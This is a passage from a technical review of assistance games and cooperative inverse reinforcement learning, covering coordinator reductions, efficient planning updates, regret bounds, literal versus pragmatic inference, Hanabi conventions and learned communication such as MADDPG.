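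The experiment used 500 random sets of preferences and tested both demonstrations on each, with either 3 or 10 points on the grid. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred preferences instead of the true ones. Two other measures compared the inferred and true rewards more directly. The instructive demonstration did better on all three, with F statistics above 962 and p < 0.0001. These figures indicate that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure how much reward it added. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in a chart. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 points than with 10.

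The robot in this experiment used an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes that the human is roughly an expert and not a teacher. Teaching helped even though the method doesn't account for it. A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from her behaviour. If it assumes she acts perfectly, she can't show which of the many preferences that lead to the same path is hers.

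### Turning two players into one planner

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by hand. In the general case of two cooperating players with private information, each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. Finding the best pair of policies is then NEXP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can solve large cases. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is the human's goal, which never changes.

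Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a construction from control theory, in which a coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ, and tells both of them what to do.

1. The coordinator gives the robot an action. The human's best action depends on θ, so she gets a decision rule instead, a table with one action for every θ she might have.
2. The human looks up her own θ and acts accordingly, and everyone sees the action.
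3. The coordinator rules out every θ for which the table listed a different action, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is Bayes' rule with each P(a | θ) equal to 1 or 0.
4. The coordinator chooses the next instructions using only the new state and the revised belief.

The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP whose hidden state combines the world state and θ. Every pair of policies in the original game has a matching policy for the coordinator with the same expected return, so solving one problem solves the other. It also follows that the robot can play optimally knowing only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

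A helper using Bayes' rule normally has to guess its partner's policy to know what an action implies. The coordinator doesn't have to guess, because it writes the policy. This is also the construction's main weakness, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody can program a real person to follow a prearranged table. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot should believe after an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with other goals.

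The coordinator's problem still takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible tables. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| possible preferences, the human could receive any of |A^H|^|Θ| tables, and the coordinator must consider each one with each robot action. If both players have three actions and there are six possible preferences, the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 possible instructions at every step. With twenty preferences, it has about 10 billion.

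### A cheaper way to plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the tables. Standard planners for a POMDP work backwards from the end of the game. They build up conditional plans, each of which gives the robot an action now and a further plan for every action the human might take in response. The human knows both the state and θ, so once the robot's plan is fixed, she can work out exactly what each of her actions would lead to. The planner can do that calculation for her and keep only her best action:

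V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a^H of Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) × V′(s′, θ)

V is the value of the robot's current plan, and V′ is the value of the plan it follows after seeing a^H. The sum is over the possible next states. This calculation is a modified Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds the best policies. It reduces the number of instructions to search from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|, or from 2,187 to 3 in the example with six preferences.

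They timed the new method against the standard one on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes and each player can add an ingredient or do nothing. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients are harder to handle than extra recipes because they give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours.

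In the solutions, the human can't simply name the dish she wants, so she teaches the robot through her actions. In one case she wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). She starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but it tells the robot that she wants a sandwich, because the robot knows she would have gone for the tomatoes if she wanted soup. In games with three ingredients, the best pair of policies always produced the right dish. When the human acted as if alone, the robot got the dish wrong up to half the time.

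The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, if her chance of taking an action depends on how good the action is. The planner then averages over the actions she might take instead of using the maximum. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the human tried to teach, even if she chose somewhat randomly. When she didn't try to teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent if she wasn't. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people teach like this, and how many steps of "she knows that I know" they go through. Malik and colleagues ran only a pilot study, which they call very preliminary.

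Games with more than a few goals need approximate methods. One from 2025, AssistanceZero, performs well in tests but has not been proven to find the best policies.

### When the preference changes every round

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game played over T rounds, where the human's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and replies. Both then see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the 2016 work, the assistant therefore learns how well its reply did, but not how well a different reply would have done.

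The players have no coordinator and each must learn its own policy during play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their joint success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have done best over all T rounds. Ordinary regret sets α to 1, but here α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which makes the target easier to reach. The researchers give algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero or below, so in the long run the players earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

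The 63 per cent comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy assigns a reply to each human action, which gives the human a menu of action-reply pairs, and she picks the best pair for her current preference. Adding a pair to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient methods for maximising submodular functions are guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

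To coordinate, the human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, and acts as if the assistant were following its part of the plan. For each of her actions, the assistant runs a separate simple learner that tries out replies and favours those that have recently earned high rewards. The human must change plans rarely, and the assistant must adapt quickly when she does. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets her spell out a new policy for the assistant as a string of actions, regret grows only as the square root of T.

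These guarantees concern the very long run. Suppose each player has ten actions, and we ignore the logarithm and take the bound's unstated constant to be 1. The T^(3/4) bound then guarantees nothing until the players have met about 600 million times. With the prearranged code, the figure is about 100,000. These are worst cases, and actual learning could be much faster. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also say that their bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

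The results also require that the sequence of preferences, which may be any sequence, is fixed before play begins. If it can react to what the players do, an adversary can keep choosing whichever preference they are currently worst at communicating. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant must name the preference to earn anything. The best fixed pair would get at least two rounds in three right, but the adversary can hold the learners to one in two, however long they play. The learners here fall short of the best pair's full score. To keep them below 63 per cent of that score, the adversary needs at least five preferences, with one fewer signal than preferences.

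People's preferences can change in response to the helper's actions even when they aren't hostile to it. For example, a diner may want something other than soup today because the helper served it yesterday. The guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

### Shared reward, known prior and fixed goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with the employees in economic theory, who have their own desires. They argue that a robot fails its owner only because it lacks information about what she wants. That is true within the model, which assumes that designers can build a robot that pursues the owner's reward.

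A small departure from shared reward can worsen communication. Suppose the paperclip robot also gets a private 0.2 for every paperclip it makes. When the human makes one of each, the robot expects 45 + 18 = 63 from making 90 paperclips and 50 + 10 = 60 from making 50 of each. It therefore makes paperclips, and a human with θ = 0.5 gets 46 instead of 51. She no longer has a reason to make one of each, so she goes back to making two of whichever she prefers. Over the range of θ where she used to make one of each, the robot's average payoff also falls, from 61 to about 57.5.

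The assumption of a known prior matters little in the paperclip game, because the robot can infer nearly everything it needs from the human's action. If she makes one of each, θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, and the robot's best reply is 50 of each whatever it believed beforehand. If she makes two paperclips, its best reply is to make 90 more, unless its prior was very odd, with almost all the weight above 0.554 concentrated just below 0.556.

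A wrong prior does more damage when actions are ambiguous. In the earlier kitchen example, a helper that starts with even odds puts the chance of an onion order at 0.73 after seeing the cook walk left once. If it wrongly starts at 0.1, it reaches only 0.23 and needs to see three trips to the left in total before an onion order looks more likely than not. If it starts at zero, its estimate stays at zero however many trips it sees.

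Fern and colleagues had the helper learn both the person's habits and how often she picks each goal, rather than assuming it starts with the right prior. They also gave a strategy for their guessing game that needs no prior knowledge of the goals' probabilities and whose losses grow only as the logarithm of the number of goals.

A helper may also be able to get better evidence about its partner's goal by changing the situations its partner faces. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a helper that announces its policy at the start of each episode, and its partner then responds. In one example, the helper can unlock doors in a maze but doesn't know which spot the human is trying to reach. People heading for different places may take the same path through one layout and different paths through another, so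 the helper can learn more by varying which doors it opens. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the helper can learn the reward function efficiently if its policies have enough effect on how the environment behaves.

Goals that change during play cause a different problem, because a helper that assumes a fixed goal gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose the kitchen helper has seen five trips to the left when the order changes from onion to tomato. It would need to see at least four trips elsewhere before tomato looked more likely. *NOPA* (2023) describes a helper for household tasks that allows for such changes with a rule for how the goal may change from step to step. If the kitchen helper started with even odds and expected a 10 per cent chance of a switch after every trip, two trips to the left would raise its belief in onion to 0.85 instead of 0.88, and allowing for a switch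 before the next trip would lower it to 0.78. It would never become as certain as a helper that assumes a fixed goal, but it would adjust sooner when the goal changed.

### Helpers with private information

The 2016 model lets both players see the whole state. In Daycare neither can, and the parent can presumably tell trees from shrubs while the child can't, so each knows something the other needs. A shared reward alone would not make the coordinator's shortcut work in Daycare.

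Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this more general case in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They ask whether a helper that fully shares its human partner's goals would ever reduce what she can see. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her strictly more information about the state.

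In one example, the human wants to install CUDA, a software package, and is looking at a list of available versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Suppose two of the six available versions are compatible. If she picks at random from all six, she succeeds one time in three, but if the assistant first removes the four incompatible ones, she always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves removing entries.

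This seems to contradict the principle that extra information never hurts someone who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense. But the proof depends on her knowing the assistant's policy. She couldn't tell from a short list alone whether the assistant had filtered it well or badly.

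The assistant doesn't need to hide anything in this way if it has no private information, or if it can freely send the human messages that she reliably understands. But it may interfere for other reasons, such as to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processing and only a little about its brand. If both machines on offer are the same type, her choice reveals only her taste in brands. An assistant that makes one of them look like a graphics machine learns about the preference that matters for later decisions. This need also disappears if the two can exchange messages freely.

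The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, the human must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the right setting and its value, while a short summary gives only the right setting. Emmons and colleagues model her as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0. At the level of rationality they assume in the example, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly even more often when the right setting is worth 7, but chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so her average falls to 3.86. The difference is small, and it depends on this model of human error.

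Hiding information also has a downside when the human has useful knowledge of her own. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The human could see the first number for every product unless the assistant hid it, and the assistant could see the second number for some of the products. When the assistant saw none of these second numbers, hiding anything lowered the reward. Hiding became more useful as the assistant saw more of them, up to a point. When it saw two and the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products and in effect choose for her. As she became more rational, hiding that many left too much of her knowledge unused.

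When both players have private information, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard again. If the players could tell each other everything they observed, the problem would reduce to a POMDP again, which is another reason to let them communicate.

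## How can ordinary actions tell a helper what its partner wants?

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and the rules allow only brief hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, points out that players can learn from why a teammate chose a move as well as from what the move does. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for actions such as scouting a map. Everyone who sees the map learns what the scout uncovers. The choice of where to look may also be informative, but only to a partner who understands how the scout makes such choices.

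*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to her destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too and both routes are equally good, a person who only wants to arrive takes each route half the time, while a person who also wants to inform the robot takes the grass. Her walk is then a pedagogic action, chosen partly to inform her partner.

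Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that she only wants to arrive, and puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pragmatic robot assumes that she would have used the grass if she could, to show that it was allowed, so it concludes that the grass is forbidden. Pragmatic inference treats an action as chosen to inform. The robot learns more from the same walk this way, but it can be badly wrong if the walker wasn't thinking about the robot.

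### The pragmatic-pedagogic account

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) combined teaching and learning from a teacher in an assistance game. They adapted a psychological model in which a teacher picks examples with the learner's conclusions in mind and the learner knows this. As in any assistance game, the helper's partner teaches only as far as it helps with the task.

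The planner also allows for human error. It assumes that the probability of the person taking action a is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the best result the team can expect after that action and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Q depends on what the robot will conclude from the action, and the robot's conclusions depend on these same probabilities. The planner therefore works backwards from the end of the task to find choices for the person and interpretations for the robot that are consistent with each other.

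In their cooking example, as in the one from Malik and colleagues, the human signals what she wants by waiting. She wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad, which needs spinach. When she waits instead of adding spinach, the pragmatic robot switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer the right recipe.

With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its human partner cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the literal pair. With a very error-prone human (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, close to chance. All these results were calculated for model humans.

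### Two shapes and four reasoners

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac in July 2026, gives an example of where literal inference fails. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the human knows which. Both shapes have a base block, a block on top of it and a block at the side. The fourth block goes at the side in the wide shape and on top in the tall shape.

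The human doesn't care where the structure stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from her first block. The robot can safely put the next block on top, since both shapes have a block there. Each player then has one block left. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Points if she wants the wide shape | Points if she wants the tall shape |
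|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fisac consider four reasoners, each of whom takes the previous one into account:

1. The lone human ignores the robot. If she wants the wide shape, she places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so she picks each half the time.
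2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching a lone human, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
3. The teaching human predicts how the literal robot will respond to each block, and chooses with that in mind.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a teaching human.

### The limit on literal inference

Let b be the robot's probability for the wide shape before the human places her second block. If she places it at the side, the literal robot's new probability is

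P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

She can't raise it further by being more careful, because the robot already assumes that she never makes a mistake. Even a faultless human acting alone who wanted the tall shape would place her block at the side half the time.

The robot should add another side block only if this probability is above one half, which requires b to be above one third. Suppose b is 0.25. If the human starts with a side block, the probability rises to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot then expects 0.8 points from another side block and 1.2 from a top one, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts with a top block, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the missing side block. A human who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible,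 meaning that she cannot correct its mistake within the step.

More generally, suppose an action is among the k best for her real goal and also among the m best for the alternative, with k no larger than m. The literal robot's belief in the real goal then rises to at most

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing. If the alternative had ten equally good actions instead of two, a single block could raise the robot's belief in the right shape from 0.25 to 0.77, and the robot would build it. The limit applies to each action separately. A second equally informative choice would raise the robot's belief from 0.4 to 0.57, but in the block game the human runs out of turns before the robot has to commit itself.

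### How a teaching human gets round it

Even the teaching human sends no clear signal when b is 0.25, because a literal robot that always picks its best option will build the tall shape after either block. She gets 0 points if she wants the wide shape and 2 if she wants the tall one, wherever she places her block, so she has no reason to prefer one placement over the other.

Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having her expect the literal robot to make mistakes, especially when its options are close in value. We can work out an example by setting the robot's reliability, the equivalent of β, to 1. After a side block the robot is nearly undecided, and adds another side block 40 per cent of the time. After a top block it is sure of the tall shape and makes the mistake of adding another top block only 12 per cent of the time. The teaching human can then expect:

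| She wants | Points if she places at the side | Points if she places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | **0.80** | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | **1.76** |

Her best block is now different for each shape. The pragmatic robot accounts for this, so it infers the wide shape from a side block and the tall shape from a top block. It then completes the right shape for 2 points, even if it started out almost certain of the wrong one.

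That certainty depends on the human always picking her better option, however small its advantage. If her own β is 1, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief from 0.25 to only 0.40, about the same as the literal limit. If her β is 5, the belief rises to 0.86. The better option's advantage also shrinks as the literal robot she imagines becomes more reliable, and is only about 0.036 points when that robot's reliability is 10. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below one third, the consistency she needs grows exponentially with the imagined robot's reliability.

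People are unlikely to do this calculation when placing blocks. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that the code can instead be seen as a focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out. That seems reasonable here, because a human who used the opposite code, placing a top block to ask for the wide shape, would already have put one block in the wrong place. Other tasks give people less reason to prefer one code. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a blue and a red button are used to request a blue or a red object, and a backwards code works as well as the obvious one.

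### When one round of reasoning is enough

A human could anticipate the pragmatic robot, a robot could anticipate her, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the players can stop this reasoning at the pragmatic robot if two conditions hold.

- Every goal has its own signals. None of the teaching human's best actions for one goal is also among her best for another.
- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start.

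In an action-separable game, the pragmatic robot identifies the goal after one action at no loss to the team, so no other pair of policies can do better. The algorithm that checks the conditions for action-separability and finds the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has, which makes it much faster than planning over beliefs.

These conditions are demanding. There must be at least as many human actions as goals, so the block example would no longer meet them with a third shape unless she also had a third kind of move. Even with two shapes, it doesn't meet them on her first turn, because all placements are equivalent then. In the paperclip-and-staple game, she has three options but infinitely many possible preferences, and she sometimes has to give up a little value to signal clearly. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work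 the cases where one action fits several goals.

In their experiments, they calculated both robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human reliability. As the human became more reliable, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's continued towards 1. In one set of calculations, it approached certainty from a starting belief of 0.01. No people took part, and the simulated human followed the same model that the pragmatic robot assumed, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether a real person would choose the right block.

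### What if the human isn't teaching?

Milli and Dragan had already asked in 2019 which mistake is worse, taking a teaching human literally or reading lessons into the behaviour of a human who isn't teaching. They proved that for any game with a shared reward, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. teaching human, pragmatic robot
2. teaching human, literal robot
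3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pragmatic robot

The literal human is the lone human of the block example. The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. The teaching human is by definition at least as good a partner for the literal robot as the literal human is. The literal robot is the best partner for the literal human, so it does at least as well with her as the pragmatic robot does. The team therefore does at least as badly when the robot mistakes a literal human for a teacher as when it mistakes a teacher for a literal human.

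To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points for their own moves. The others were told that a learner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pragmatic robot guess the rules from each participant's moves.

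As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. It had been more accurate than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

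Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

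Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better for predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want. In their example with nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. (The paper prints the second figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison, but the data in the example give 0.148.) They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them infer more from people's behaviour.

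### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In a brief response to this objection, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to what the human does, even if its model of her is inaccurate. This gives her more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to keep acting on a wrong belief.

The block example shows what each side has in mind. With b at 0.25, and a human who makes no mistakes, the chances of getting the right shape are:

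| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the wide shape | 0% | 100% |
| Wants the tall shape and teaches | 100% | 100% |
| Wants the tall shape and ignores the robot | 100% | 50% |

The pragmatic robot gives everyone a way to get what they want, which supports the 2026 argument. But people who don't know the code can get the wrong shape, as when someone who wants the tall one happens to start at the side.

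If a quarter of people want the wide shape, the literal robot succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot succeeds 100 per cent of the time if everyone teaches and 62.5 per cent if nobody does, so it does better than the literal robot if more than a third of people teach. That threshold is much higher when few people want the wide shape, rising to about 98 per cent if only one person in a hundred wants it and the robot knows this.

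The comparison changes if the robot's starting belief is wrong. Suppose it gives the wide shape a probability of 0.01 when half of all people want it. The literal robot then fails half the time, while the pragmatic robot fails only a quarter of the time, even if nobody teaches. A pragmatic reading therefore limits the harm from bad starting beliefs. Whether this benefit outweighs its drawbacks depends on how bad those beliefs are likely to be and how many people teach.

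The ranking of the four pairings can't settle this, because it compares two kinds of misunderstanding without accounting for how often each occurs. The tile experiment is evidence against using the pragmatic robot with real teachers, but its participants took many steps, so a literal robot could gather evidence gradually and depended less on any single action. Nobody has yet tested both robots with people in a task like the block game, where the robot has to work from one action.

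### How much people read into choices

Records of Hanabi games give some idea of how people behave when their partners can choose what to reveal. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each card played would fail if the hints carried only their literal meaning. For example, if the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card and three are playable, its literal chance of failure is 5/8. If such cards fail less often than this, the partner's choice of hints must have conveyed more than their literal meaning, provided the shuffle was fair and the player had no other source of information.

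In games between two people, the cards played had a literal failure rate of 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of them actually failed. These players came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so they probably read more into hints than casual players would.

The gap depended heavily on the partner. In another set of games, people played with one of three AI agents, Full, Intentional or Outer, assigned at random for each game. Full and Intentional chose hints to prompt particular actions from the human, while Outer gave informative hints without accounting for how the human would interpret the intent behind them. People took similar literal risks with all three.

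| AI partner | Literal failure rate of the human's plays | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

The difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared how the same people did with different partners. People were willing to act on cards that weren't literally safe, and this worked much better when the partner had chosen its hints with the person's next move in mind.

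Full also interpreted people's hints as signals to play or discard. Its own plays failed 15.4 per cent of the time, about 17 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, which suggests that people's hints carried extra meaning too. Intentional and Outer almost never failed, because they played almost only cards that were certain to succeed. Reading more into a hint lets a player act sooner but leads to some mistakes. We can't tell from the size of the gap whether acting sooner was worth those mistakes. Nor can we tell whether the players reasoned about intent or had just learned what tended to work.

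### Learning a code by trial and error

Most learning agents don't explicitly work out what their partner thinks, so they have to discover by chance both how to send a signal and how to respond to it.

The block game shows why this is hard. If a quarter of games call for the wide shape, players who have learned to behave like the lone human and the literal robot average 1.5 points. If only the robot changes, and answers side blocks with side blocks, the average drops to 1.25. If only the human changes, and always asks for the tall shape with a top block, the average stays at 1.5. If both change, it rises to 2. The robot gains from changing only once the human uses a top block for more than two thirds of her tall shapes, and until then she earns no more by using one. The pointing child in Daycare has a similar problem when the parent hasn't learned to respond.

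The robot's experiments may give a human who wants the tall shape a reason to choose the top block, depending on how the robot explores. If it acts at random a fixed share of the time, mistakes are equally common after side and top blocks, so she still has no reason to choose the top. If it explores more when its options seem close in value, it makes more mistakes after side blocks, and she learns to avoid side blocks. The same effect gave the teaching human her signal.

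*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) shows that a sender's signals are also harder to read when it explores by acting at random. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and three possible actions, and the sender signals each goal with a different action. If the sender never explores, its signal identifies the goal with certainty. If it picks an action at random half the time, the receiver can be only 80 per cent sure of the goal.

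One way to help a receiver learn to read its partner's actions is to show it, during training, what the partner would have done if it hadn't been exploring. In a test game, two players each hold a private card, and the second player sees the first one's action before choosing its own. The pair can always earn 8 points without communicating, but can earn 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Agents that learned independently averaged about 9.5, and this method raised the average to 9.97. Independent learners can therefore gain most of the benefit of signalling through actions in a very small game, where they are likely to try every combination.

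Another approach is to reward informative behaviour directly. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2018) gave agents an extra reward for actions that helped a partner infer their private information. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), a teacher that has reached a goal tries to infer that goal from its own movements, and earns a bonus if it is right. Suppose a green and a red block lie close together, and the teacher wants to show that the blue block belongs next to the green one. It can make this clear by moving the green block to the blue one, because moving the blue block would leave it near both the green and the red.

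The learner in that study trains on its own movements in the same way, to get better at interpreting the teacher's. Together the two methods sped up learning and reduced confusion about goals, especially with few demonstrations. But each agent used its own policy to interpret the other's behaviour, which was reasonable because both had the same abilities and goals. A parent that can pick from trees would misjudge a child's failed attempts if it interpreted them this way.

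Wang and colleagues removed much of the problem by giving agents a shared dictionary. In their Revealing Goals game, four agents move around a grid and can see each other's destinations but not their own. An agent can uncover a neighbouring square, which shows everyone whether it holds their goal. The researchers assigned a message to each direction of uncovering, so a partner could always decode it, but the agents still had to learn which message to send and how to use it. Agents with the dictionary scored 2.17 times as much as agents without it.

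By contrast, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) starts with agents that don't rely on arbitrary codes. At the first level, an agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, so it takes hints almost literally. Agents at this level scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi. Each higher level interprets moves as if an agent from the level below had made them, much like the four reasoners in the block game. When Fukushima and colleagues paired these agents with others of the same level, the literal failure rate of the cards they played rose from 7.8 per cent at level one to 24.1 per cent at level five, while actual failures fell from 6.3 to 2.4 per cent.

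They also paired agents from different levels. When a level-one agent in the first seat played with a level-five partner, the cards that no hint had pointed to failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal prediction. One likely reason is that the level-five agent tends to point out playable cards, so a card it hasn't pointed out is probably not playable, and a level-one agent hasn't learned to infer this.

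## Do agents learn to use messages, and to use them truthfully?

The child in Daycare can only point to a fruit by trying to pick it. Many other games let agents send messages, usually symbols that start with no meaning and affect only the agents that receive them. These messages help only if the sender chooses them based on what it knows and the receiver acts on them. If the two want different things, the sender also needs a reason to tell the truth.

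### The speaker and the listener

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tests a speaker and a listener on a task with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the target. The speaker sees the target's colour but can't move. The listener can move and sees all three landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. The speaker sends a symbol at every step, and the pair's shared reward is higher the closer the listener is to the target.

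The pair only needs one symbol for each colour. But the pair usually failed when each agent learned separately, with any of five standard methods. Typically, the listener ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. In one example, the speaker repeated the same symbol.

A listener that hears nothing useful has good reason to go to the middle of the landmarks. If the landmarks form a triangle with sides of length 1, the middle is 0.58 from each of them, while a landmark picked at random is on average 0.67 from the target. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) uses a version of the task that penalises the squared distance, which makes the difference larger (0.33 against 0.67). Once the listener goes to the middle whatever it hears, every symbol earns the same reward, so neither player has a reason to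 change first.

Early in training, a speaker can also lose reward for sending the right symbol if the listener moves the wrong way. Lowe and colleagues suspected that this inconsistent feedback was a main cause of the failures. Standard methods could learn a code if the listener only had to name the colour in a single step, or if everything always started in the same evenly spaced positions.

Their solution was MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each agent's critic more information than the agent itself has:

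1. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.
2. During training, agent i's critic estimates a value Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N), where x can include every player's observations and a_1 to a_N are the actions of all N players.
3. Each agent shifts towards the actions that its own critic values more highly.
4. After training, the agents act without the critics.

The speaker's critic takes the listener's move as an input. If the speaker signals red and the listener moves away from the red landmark, the critic can therefore learn to attribute the bad result to the move instead of the symbol. Because the critic's inputs include every agent's actions, the environment also no longer seems to change its rules whenever another agent changes its policy.

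| Method | Listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.33 |

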